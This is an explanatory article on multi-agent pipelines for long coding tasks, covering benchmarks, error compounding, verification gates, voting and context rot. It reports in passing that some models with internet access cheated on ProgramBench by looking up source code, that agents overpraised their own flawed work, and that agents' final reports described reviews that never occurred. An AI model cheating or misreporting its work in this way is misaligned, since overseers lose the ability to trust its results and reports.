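# Multi-agent pipelines for long software tasks: stages, context isolation and verification feedback

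## Coding agents, long tasks and the idea of a pipeline

A multi-agent pipeline uses several AI agents instead of one to build a large piece of software. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the job and assigns the parts to workers. Each worker has a separate conversation, so it sees only its own part and whatever it looks up. A check then runs on the combined result, and an agent repairs whatever fails. Developers build these pipelines largely because one agent working alone for hours tends to make worse and worse decisions. In experiments, whether several agents do better than one, and how much they cost, has depended heavily on the model, the task and the date.

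### What an agent does in one turn

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much energy such systems use, divides each turn into three steps: calling the model, extracting an action from its reply, and executing that action. Suppose the job is to fix a crash in a date parser. The software around the model sends it the bug report, a list of tools and standing instructions. The model replies with text that includes a command, such as a search for a function name in all the files. The software extracts the command, runs it and appends the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, whose next command might open a file, change six lines or run the tests. This continues until the model replies that it has finished, or until the time or money runs out.

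The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever the agent has found out about the job is either in files on disk or in the conversation. The model can take in only a limited amount of conversation at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The instructions, every file the agent opened, every test log and every abandoned attempt take up space in it. When Cho and colleagues ran a single agent on bug fixes with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it wrote about 17,000 tokens per task and read about 2.8 million. Nearly all of the reading was earlier conversation, which the server had cached from previous calls. On a long job the conversation eventually outgrows the window, and the agent's decisions often get worse well before that, an effect known as context rot.

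The software around the model is the harness. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the tools, the sandbox in which commands run, memory, permission limits, validators and the loop itself. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in mini-SWE-agent, using this harness because it does very little, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. *HarnessPro* (2026) contains a more elaborate harness for the same benchmark, with an instruction file, a policy file and a small script that tracks the budget. Under its instructions, the agent builds a program from documentation and trial runs of the original, compares the two, and reserves enough time for a clean rebuild at the end.

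A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial coding products without swapping models between them, reasoning that training may have fitted each model to the tools and conventions of its own harness.

### Repairing an issue and building a program

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and must produce a change that passes the maintainers' tests. The task is bounded because the program already exists, its design is settled, and the right change is often only dozens of lines long.

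A long-horizon task is a chain of many dependent steps that would take a skilled person many hours or an agent hundreds of actions. The usual example is writing a complete program. In the long-horizon benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, the reference solutions average between 800 and 54,400 lines, depending on the benchmark and the difficulty group. These tasks are hard partly because they are long and partly because later steps depend on earlier choices. If an agent chooses the wrong data format at step 40, it builds everything that follows on that format and may not discover the mistake until step 400.

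Four benchmarks of the longer kind come up repeatedly below, and they differ mostly in what the agent has to go on.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What scores the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bounded) | An issue and the existing code | The maintainers' tests |
| ProgramBench | A compiled program it can run, and the documentation | Hidden tests of the program's behaviour |
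| NL2Repo | A written specification and an empty workspace | Tests of the finished repository |
| Commit0 | The skeleton of a library, with the function bodies missing, and the tests | The tests it could see |
| LoopsBench | A series of development units that depend on one another | Tests of the resulting code |

To build ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compiled 200 open-source programs and removed the source code and tests. The agent gets only the compiled program and its manual, and must write new source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original as a reference program on any input to see the correct output. It cannot read the file's contents, because the permissions allow only execution, and it has no internet connection. The task instructions reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also forbid submitting a thin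 wrapper around the original program. When Yang and colleagues instead gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of them, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on about half the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A separate agent with access to the original source wrote the hidden tests used for scoring, a median of 770 per program. Each test runs a command and checks observable results such as the printed output, the exit code or the files the program leaves behind. The agent under test never sees the tests, but it could in principle have observed every tested behavior by running the same commands on the reference program. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635. In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for any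 program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

Benchmarks differ in what an agent can check its work against, which matters a great deal for a pipeline because the repair stage depends on failed checks. In Commit0, the agent can run the scoring tests as often as it wants. In ProgramBench, it has to come up with the inputs, but it can run the reference program to get the correct output for each. NL2Repo, which has 104 tasks, gives the agent neither the scoring tests nor a reference program. The agent has to write its own tests from the specification, and if it misreads a sentence, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, so the tests won't catch it.

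LoopsBench adds dependence over time, because an agent that does an early unit badly has to build on that work later. Li and colleagues estimate that running all 112 tasks once costs $11,354, and they ran a quarter of them. Such small samples are a recurring weakness in the evidence on long tasks.

### Plan, implement, verify, repair

One ProgramBench task is to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. It has more than twenty subcommands, including ones that convert, count and sample sequences. They all read the same file formats but are otherwise largely independent, so the tool is a good candidate for dividing up.

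Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code, a coding product running the model Kimi K3, had a limit of 40 minutes. In the planning stage, which took 17.5 minutes, the main agent acted as orchestrator. It tried out the reference program, then wrote the shared code: a reader for the sequence files, a dispatcher that sends each subcommand to the right function, and a build script. It then started 20 workers at once and divided 22 subcommands among them. Each worker got the names of the files it should write, a description of the shared code, and instructions to compare its results with the reference program. The main agent intended to join the pieces and test the whole program once the workers had finished.

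Kimi Code never got that far. It had assumed that workers could run for two hours and waited for all 20 to report, but only two did before the other 18 were stopped at the 40-minute limit. Five of those 18 had already written their source files but had not reported it. The program Kimi Code submitted built, but it lacked the *seq* subcommand and passed 92 of 440 tests.

A verify stage would have caught this within seconds. The verifier, here a script that runs the new program and the reference program on the same inputs, would have shown that the new one responds to *seq* with "unrecognized command". A repair stage would then have passed that message, with the command that produced it, to the worker responsible for *seq* or to a fresh one, and run the comparison again. Checking and repairing continue until everything passes or the budget runs out. Pipelines vary in each of these parts. Some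 plan only once, while others plan again after every round. The verifier can be a test suite, a reference program or another agent told to look for faults. The orchestrator can also take workers' results one at a time as they arrive, which would have helped here.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 studies and describes a family of systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which each agent has a role with set responsibilities. The designs of 2023 and 2024 resembled a small software company, with one agent planning, another coding and another reviewing or testing. Developers fixed the order of the roles in advance, and each agent passed its work to the next. Such a system is easy to follow and debug, but its developers have to guess how a task will divide before anyone has looked at it. In later systems, a central orchestrator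 picks the next agent at each step. Current products let the main agent decide whether to delegate at all, and Li and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. Claude Code's main agent writes a script that schedules the parallel stages and specifies which ones must wait for others. Kimi Code's main agent launches a batch of workers from a shared template and waits for an ordered report. Codex's main agent keeps working while it exchanges messages with its workers, which can start workers of their own. Delegating at run time suits tasks whose structure only becomes clear along the way, but the model can divide the work badly, as it did with seqtk.

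### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that agents can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), came out on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the update that takes the figure from the news site The Information. The length of task agents can handle has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

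These numbers are 50% time horizons. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent on it several times, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the probability that the agent succeeds is modelled as *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* ln *t* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each agent. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, where ln *t* = *a*/*b*. An agent with a 40-hour horizon therefore has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 40 hours. The horizon measures the person's time, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

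An agent's reliability also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A second attempt, or a check followed by a repair, has a clear chance of helping on the inconsistent tasks. Simply rerunning the agent on tasks it always fails is unlikely to help much.

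The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. If the same held for the November figure, a 40-hour week could mean anywhere from about 17 to about 92 hours. The human times behind that figure are also mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from 30 minutes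 to 5 hours was a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30.

METR counts a task as long only if it cannot be trivially split into independent pieces, a detail that matters more for pipelines than any of these error bars. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand agents could share them. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Most real software lies somewhere between the two. The subcommands of seqtk can be written almost independently once somebody has written the file reader, whereas the parts of a database or a compiler interact in many places, and the workers have to agree on how each interaction works.

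## How errors add up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. If a single wrong step spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. At 99.9% per step, those chances rise to about 90% and 37%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a task about ten times as long at the same chance of success.

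Splitting the steps among several agents does not change this arithmetic. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-fixing pipeline in which a planner, a coder, a tester, a debugger and a critic work in turn. If all five must succeed, the pipeline's chance of success is the product of their individual chances. To beat a single agent that succeeds 80% of the time, each of the five would have to succeed more than 95.6% of the time. Kumar and colleagues expect this to be possible because each agent has a narrower job. But the product leaves out the debugger's ability to correct the coder's mistakes, which is the most useful feature of the design.

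### Chains of real coding requests

The simple formula works surprisingly well on real code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent received each request in a new conversation and started from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests scored the agent's work on every request, but the agent never saw the results. The study tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

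The agents completed about 95% of requests when given one at a time on sound code. If failures were independent, 36% of 20-request chains (0.95²⁰) would finish without one. On average, 39% finished without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Cuadron and Gupta also measured how often a chain with no failures so far had its first one, which was about 3% of requests for Opus 5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Compounding each model's rate over 20 requests overestimated its share of chains without failures by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Every request started a new conversation, so a long conversation cannot explain why chains failed.

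The formula no longer holds after the first failure, because later requests build on faulty code. The next request failed about twice as often. Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier requests were broken and 78.1% when three or more were. Part of the difference arises because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

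### Mistakes that agents repair

Agents also fix many of their own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the formula *p*ⁿ, *p* therefore has to be the chance that a step leaves no lasting error, rather than the chance that it makes no error at all.

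Whether an error lasts depends partly on whether it produces a visible sign. In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake only showed at step 23, when Git, the version-control program, reported that it was not in a repository. Across the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

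Agents may fail to correct an error even when there is visible evidence of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it does not show how often agents act on such evidence and succeed. It does show that adding more agents does not guarantee that one of them will correct a mistake.

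### Whether the error rate changes with length

If *p* falls as tasks get longer, measuring it on short tasks will make long tasks look easier than they are. The evidence on whether *p* falls comes from two kinds of data that are easy to confuse.

One kind of evidence compares success on short tasks with success on long ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. Each agent then has a half-life, so if it completes half of two-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of four-hour ones. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such data cannot show whether it does, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half its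 tasks and at 10% per minute on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average is about 1.5%, although the failure rate on each task has not changed.

The other kind of data compares the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, 573 of 800 runs got them right. The average error rate per step was about 0.6% in the short version and 1.4% in the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps had little effect in itself. A second open model showed a larger drop.

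Experiments with agents show the same pattern, with more noise. In Mittal (2026), *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. A constant failure rate per link that gives 67% success at eight links would give 45% at sixteen. The tasks were synthetic and most of the models were older. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains of real requests, the rise was smaller and differed by model, though no model had a lower first-failure rate in the last quarter of the chain than in the first. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 3.3% to 6.7% per request, while Kimi K3's barely moved, from 5.1% to 5.4%.

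The type of work also matters. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

### What a gate changes

A gate is a check that a stage must pass before the next one starts. Suppose each attempt at a stage is right with probability *s*. The verifier catches a bad result with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a good one with probability *f*. After a rejection, the agent retries from scratch, and we assume for now that attempts are independent.

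An attempt can get through the gate in two ways. Either it is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability *s*(1 − *f*), or it is wrong and the verifier misses the fault, with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). The chance that an accepted stage is right is therefore

*s*(1 − *f*) / [*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

The denominator is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by it. The table shows this number for a pipeline of ten stages, each with *s* = 0.8.

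| Verifier | An accepted stage is right | All ten stages are right | Expected attempts, ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% | 10 |
| *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 | 88% | 29% | 11.6 |
| *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 | 97% | 77% | 12.8 |
| *d* = 0.99, *f* = 0.05 | 99.7% | 97% | 13.1 |
| *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5 | 95% | 61% | 23.8 |

A verifier with *d* = 0.9 raises the chance of finishing correctly sevenfold with only 28% more attempts, because the pipeline repeats only the stages that failed. False alarms mostly add attempts, while missed faults lower the chance of a correct result.

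The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the gate, the odds that a stage is right are 4 to 1. The gate multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is 9.5 when the verifier catches 90% of bad results and 1.9 when it catches half. A verifier that accepts good and bad work equally often leaves the odds unchanged. Cuadron and Gupta's AI reviewers, which judged finished code without the hidden tests, were not much better than that.

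Their experiments on false alarms are consistent with the table. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions at random lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. The other 2% broke it, which the formula doesn't account for.

Real pipelines also limit the number of attempts. With *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and at most three attempts per stage, about 10% of ten-stage runs would run out of attempts at some stage, and the chance of finishing correctly would drop from 77% to about 69%.

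### Retries that repeat the same mistake

The table's weakest assumption is that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. At the opposite extreme, the agent always gets 80% of stages right and always gets the other 20% wrong. With *d* = 0.9, the verifier lets a bad version of a failing stage through by chance after about ten attempts. All ten stages are still right only 11% of the time, and the pipeline needs about 28 attempts. The gate is then useful only if the pipeline gives up after a few rejections and asks for help.

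Real agents fall between these extremes, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analysed repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 software issues. The difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Retrying can help only with the variation between runs. Newer models show the same pattern on Cuadron and Gupta's chains, where the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts on average. Eight independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success, but only 71% of chains had at least one success in eight attempts.

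Telling the agent that it failed does not make its next attempts independent either. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, and repeated the message after each unsuccessful repair. The models fixed about 30% of their failures in the first round. Eight independent rounds at that rate would fix 94%, but the models fixed only 54–59%, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. This helps explain why a gate achieved much less in practice than in the table. The hidden tests caught nearly every fault, yet one message and one repair round after each failed request raised average chain completion only from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than one on code that had been right the first time.

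Switching to another model may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. Some of these shared failures may come from the benchmark, as an AI judge initially suspected that about a quarter of first failures involved a faulty test or one stricter than the specification. Similarly, if a pipeline's plan is ambiguous, every worker may misread it in the same way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore recommends changing something between attempts, because an agent with the same prompt, evidence and files has no new information and may start from the same false premise.

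### Hard stages and parts that do not fit

An average success rate can also hide one very hard stage. Suppose nine stages have *s* = 0.88 and the tenth has *s* = 0.08, for an average of 0.8. With *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the chance of getting all ten right is 40%, compared with 77% if every stage had *s* = 0.8. Most of the work at the hard stage is bad, so 55% of what the verifier accepts there is wrong, even though it catches 90% of the bad work. The pipeline therefore needs its best verifier at the stage where the agent fails most often.

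Multiplying the stages' success rates together assumes that ten correct parts make a correct whole. If correct parts fit together only 80% of the time, the 77% in the table becomes 62%, however good the stage checks are. On Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the models passed the last request's own tests in 84–94% of cases, but in 29–55% of chains some earlier test was failing by then. In one case, an agent redesigned a set of function wrappers after concluding that there was no earlier contract to preserve. It had written the wrappers itself at request 8, and the redesign broke two of that request's tests. Rerunning every earlier check at each gate would catch this kind of damage, but not a fault where two modules meet if nobody has written a test for it.

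### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme form of dividing a task and checking the work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. For each move, a new agent received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

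No verifier knew the right answer. Instead, several agents answered the same question, and the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k* has a mirror image in which the rival wins. The winner has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second. A step is therefore right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), and all *n* steps are right with probability

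1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and a million steps, success without voting is practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes raises the chance of success to about 36%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and each step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, which is roughly four here. The result depends on keeping the steps small. If each agent made a thousand moves before answers were compared, two agents would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the cost would be more than ten thousand times higher.

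GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes. The system solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. This filter mainly reduced correlated mistakes. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict. Even with it, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

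Software work rarely divides this way. The steps of the Hanoi solution were known in advance and the prompt gave the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. In a software project, much of the work is deciding what the steps are, and an agent can get that wrong too. A change to a program may also depend on code in dozens of files, whereas a Hanoi position fits in a few lines.

The system counted two votes as the same only if they matched exactly, but two correct versions of a function will usually differ in their text. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If only 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on the same misreading of the specification, the chance of choosing correctly falls to about 16% when a lead of four is required. The software work that best fits these conditions is probably mechanical, such as replacing one outdated function call in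 a thousand files. For most other code, a pipeline has to compare what the programs do when they run.

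## What goes wrong when one agent works for hours

After six hours of work, an agent has a much longer conversation and a larger codebase in which it can break things. People who run long sessions often blame context rot for several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Clearing old messages out of the conversation, for example, won't repair a module that the agent damaged an hour ago. The evidence is also uneven. Researchers have measured context rot most carefully in agents that search the web, and the evidence for some of the best-known failures of coding agents comes from one company's observations of its own models.

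### Context rot

The usual explanation for context rot is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. In each of a model's attention heads, the weights on the earlier tokens add up to one, so irrelevant text takes weight away from relevant text. If a head gives one important token 1,000 times the weight of any other, that token gets half of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 1% among 100,000. Trained models can concentrate attention much more sharply, so this example shows only the direction of the effect. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes long-running agents that retry approaches they had already noted as failures, forget which files they have read, and write shorter and less coherent replies, but it doesn't measure these symptoms.

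Early studies gave a model one long prompt and asked about a fact in it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the fact was in the middle, and in 2025 a report by the database company Chroma helped make "context rot" the common name for the decline in performance as prompts get longer. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models have changed and an agent's conversation differs from a long document. The conversation grows over many turns, and the agent wrote much of it, including the mistakes.

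*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured context rot in working agents. It tested four open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5, on three sets of research questions, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take a lot of browsing, ended long before the window was full, when the agent either gave up or submitted a wrong answer that, by its own reasoning, it had not confirmed. This happened in 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's.

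Accuracy also fell sharply as runs got longer, but that alone proves little, because hard questions take longer. Xia and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. Failed attempts at these questions also often ended with the agent giving up or guessing, so the agents were stopping on questions they could solve.

The content of the conversation mattered as well as its length. An AI judge marked each step that repeated a failed attempt or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more such steps were generally more likely to end in giving up or guessing. Telling the agent to keep searching only reduced the share of GLM-4.7 runs that ended this way on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. When the harness instead replaced the conversation with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the share dropped to 1.4%. The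 agent and the questions were the same, so the accumulated record of failed searches probably made it stop.

Mittal argues that the number of steps, not the length of the conversation, lowers the chance of success. The experiment presented the same chains of up to 32 simple operations, such as updates to account balances, in different ways. When the operations arrived one per turn, each doubling of their number cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the harness shortened the history and carried forward only the current state, each doubling cut the odds by about 50%. When all the operations were in a single prompt, success was lower throughout but declined at about the same rate as with one per turn.

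This is weak evidence against context rot. Thirty-two short operations take up only a small part of a modern context window, and the shortened history may have lacked information the model needed. In Zhao's arithmetic test, longer prompts accounted for most of the extra errors. Long conversations and long chains of steps probably each reduce reliability, and careless trimming can reduce it further.

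For coding, the closest measurement is in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which started from code that a single agent had written over 8 to 12 hours on hard ProgramBench tasks. Over the next hour, an agent that resumed the old conversation made slower progress than one that took over the same code with an empty conversation. This held for all three tasks and both models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The code was identical, so the old conversation must have slowed the agent. But the harness had been summarizing that conversation, so the comparison cannot separate context rot from the loss of detail in summaries.

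### Details lost in compaction

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Codex does this by default when the conversation reaches 90% of the configured window, while other harnesses do it at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that if a harness waits until the window is nearly full, the agent has already worked for many steps among outdated and mistaken text. Summarizing at fixed intervals may interrupt a line of reasoning. In one BrowseComp run, a summary made this way dropped four facts that the agent had already verified, and the model had to guess.

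An agent's conversation is compacted into a summary many times during a long run. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 33 windows per run in Codex's goal mode, which keeps an agent working towards a stated objective. Each compaction or restart began a new window. If a detail had a 98% chance of surviving each summary, it would have only about a 50% chance of surviving 34 of them. The agent can look up anything that is also in a file, so the details most at risk are those that exist only in the conversation, such as why it rejected a design or which fixes it has already tried.

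Compaction still helped the search agents more than it hurt them. On BrowseComp, summarizing at 32,000 tokens raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 34% to 49%. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 42% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because they reached the 100-turn limit. The agent may have made some of the extra calls to recover information that a summary had dropped, but the totals don't show whether it did.

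Xia and colleagues also tried deleting search results older than three turns instead of summarizing them. Deletion was less accurate than summarizing on BrowseComp (42% against 49%) but more accurate on BrowseComp-Plus (80% against 74%), where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents. Which details an agent can safely lose evidently depends on the task.

### Wrapping up as the limit approaches

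Some models start wrapping up as the context window fills, even though much of the work remains. Anthropic calls this behavior "context anxiety" in an engineering post about agents that build whole applications. Its engineers observed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up as the conversation approached the model's estimate of its limit.

Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued from a shortened version of the conversation. Anthropic's engineers had to clear the conversation completely between sessions and give the next agent a written account of the state of the work. The behavior largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5. The engineers then dropped the resets and let one session run through the whole build with automatic compaction. The post gives no rates, so it is unclear how often Sonnet 4.5 did this or whether other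 companies' models do.

The search agents in Xia and colleagues' experiments also stopped early, but for a different reason, since most of their windows were still empty. Coding agents also stop early when their own checks pass but many hidden tests still fail. An operator can often tell these cases apart from how full the window was when the agent stopped, whether its last check had passed, and whether its final messages mention running out of room. Without this information, an operator could easily enlarge the window for an agent that already had enough space.

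### Praising its own work

Anthropic's engineers also found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good, but it also appeared on tasks with checkable results. When the engineers gave the judging to a separate Claude agent, that agent at first found real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially and miss faults in unusual cases.

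These are one team's observations, with no count of how often they occurred, but other evidence points the same way. The AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments could barely tell good code from bad. Lyu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Smyth and colleagues, who found that agents' final reports described reviews that did not appear in the record of the run.

An agent can overrate its own work in a short job as easily as in a long one, but this does more harm in a long run because the agent decides for itself when to move on, and everything afterwards builds on what it approved. In one comparison, Anthropic asked a single Opus 4.5 agent to build an editor for making retro video games. The result looked roughly as expected at first, but in the game the characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to input. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken,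 and nothing on the screen showed where. A check that started a game and pressed a key would have caught the fault.

### Reworking the same code

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested whether more time helps a single agent finish its task by raising its limit from 100 turns to 200. They used PaperBench, in which the agent reproduces the main results of a machine-learning paper and an AI judge grades the code, and 16 Python libraries from Commit0.

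| Benchmark and model | Score with 100 turns | Average turns used | Runs that reached 100 | Effect of allowing 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 2 of 20 | Lower score |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 76.5 | 2 of 20 | Little gain |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 58.3 | 2 of 20 | Little gain |
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 84.5 | 8 of 16 | Little gain |
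| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 87.4 | 12 of 16 | Little gain |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 64.8 | 4 of 16 | Lower score |

Geng and Neubig conclude that a single agent cannot make use of more turns, but their run records suggest that this is only partly right. On PaperBench, agents stopped on their own before the old limit in 18 of every 20 runs, so raising it could hardly have affected those runs. The lower score for Sonnet 4.5 may be chance. GLM 4.7 on Commit0 is a better test, because 12 of its 16 runs used all 100 turns without finishing the job. Another 100 turns helped little, even though the agent could see which tests were still failing.

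Lyu and colleagues gave single agents far more time, up to 20 hours on each of three hard ProgramBench tasks. Each time the agent declared itself finished, the harness reported how much time remained and prompted it to keep comparing its program with the reference program. Scores climbed quickly at first and then slowly, as the agent kept making small edits to the same code.

The clearest case was delta, a tool for displaying the differences between files. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent had worked on it for hours when Lyu and colleagues resumed its conversation. The agent's notes listed one open item, syntax highlighting, and it checked nothing else for the first hour. Six hours later, the program still passed the same tests. Agents that started on the same code with an empty conversation checked a wider range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

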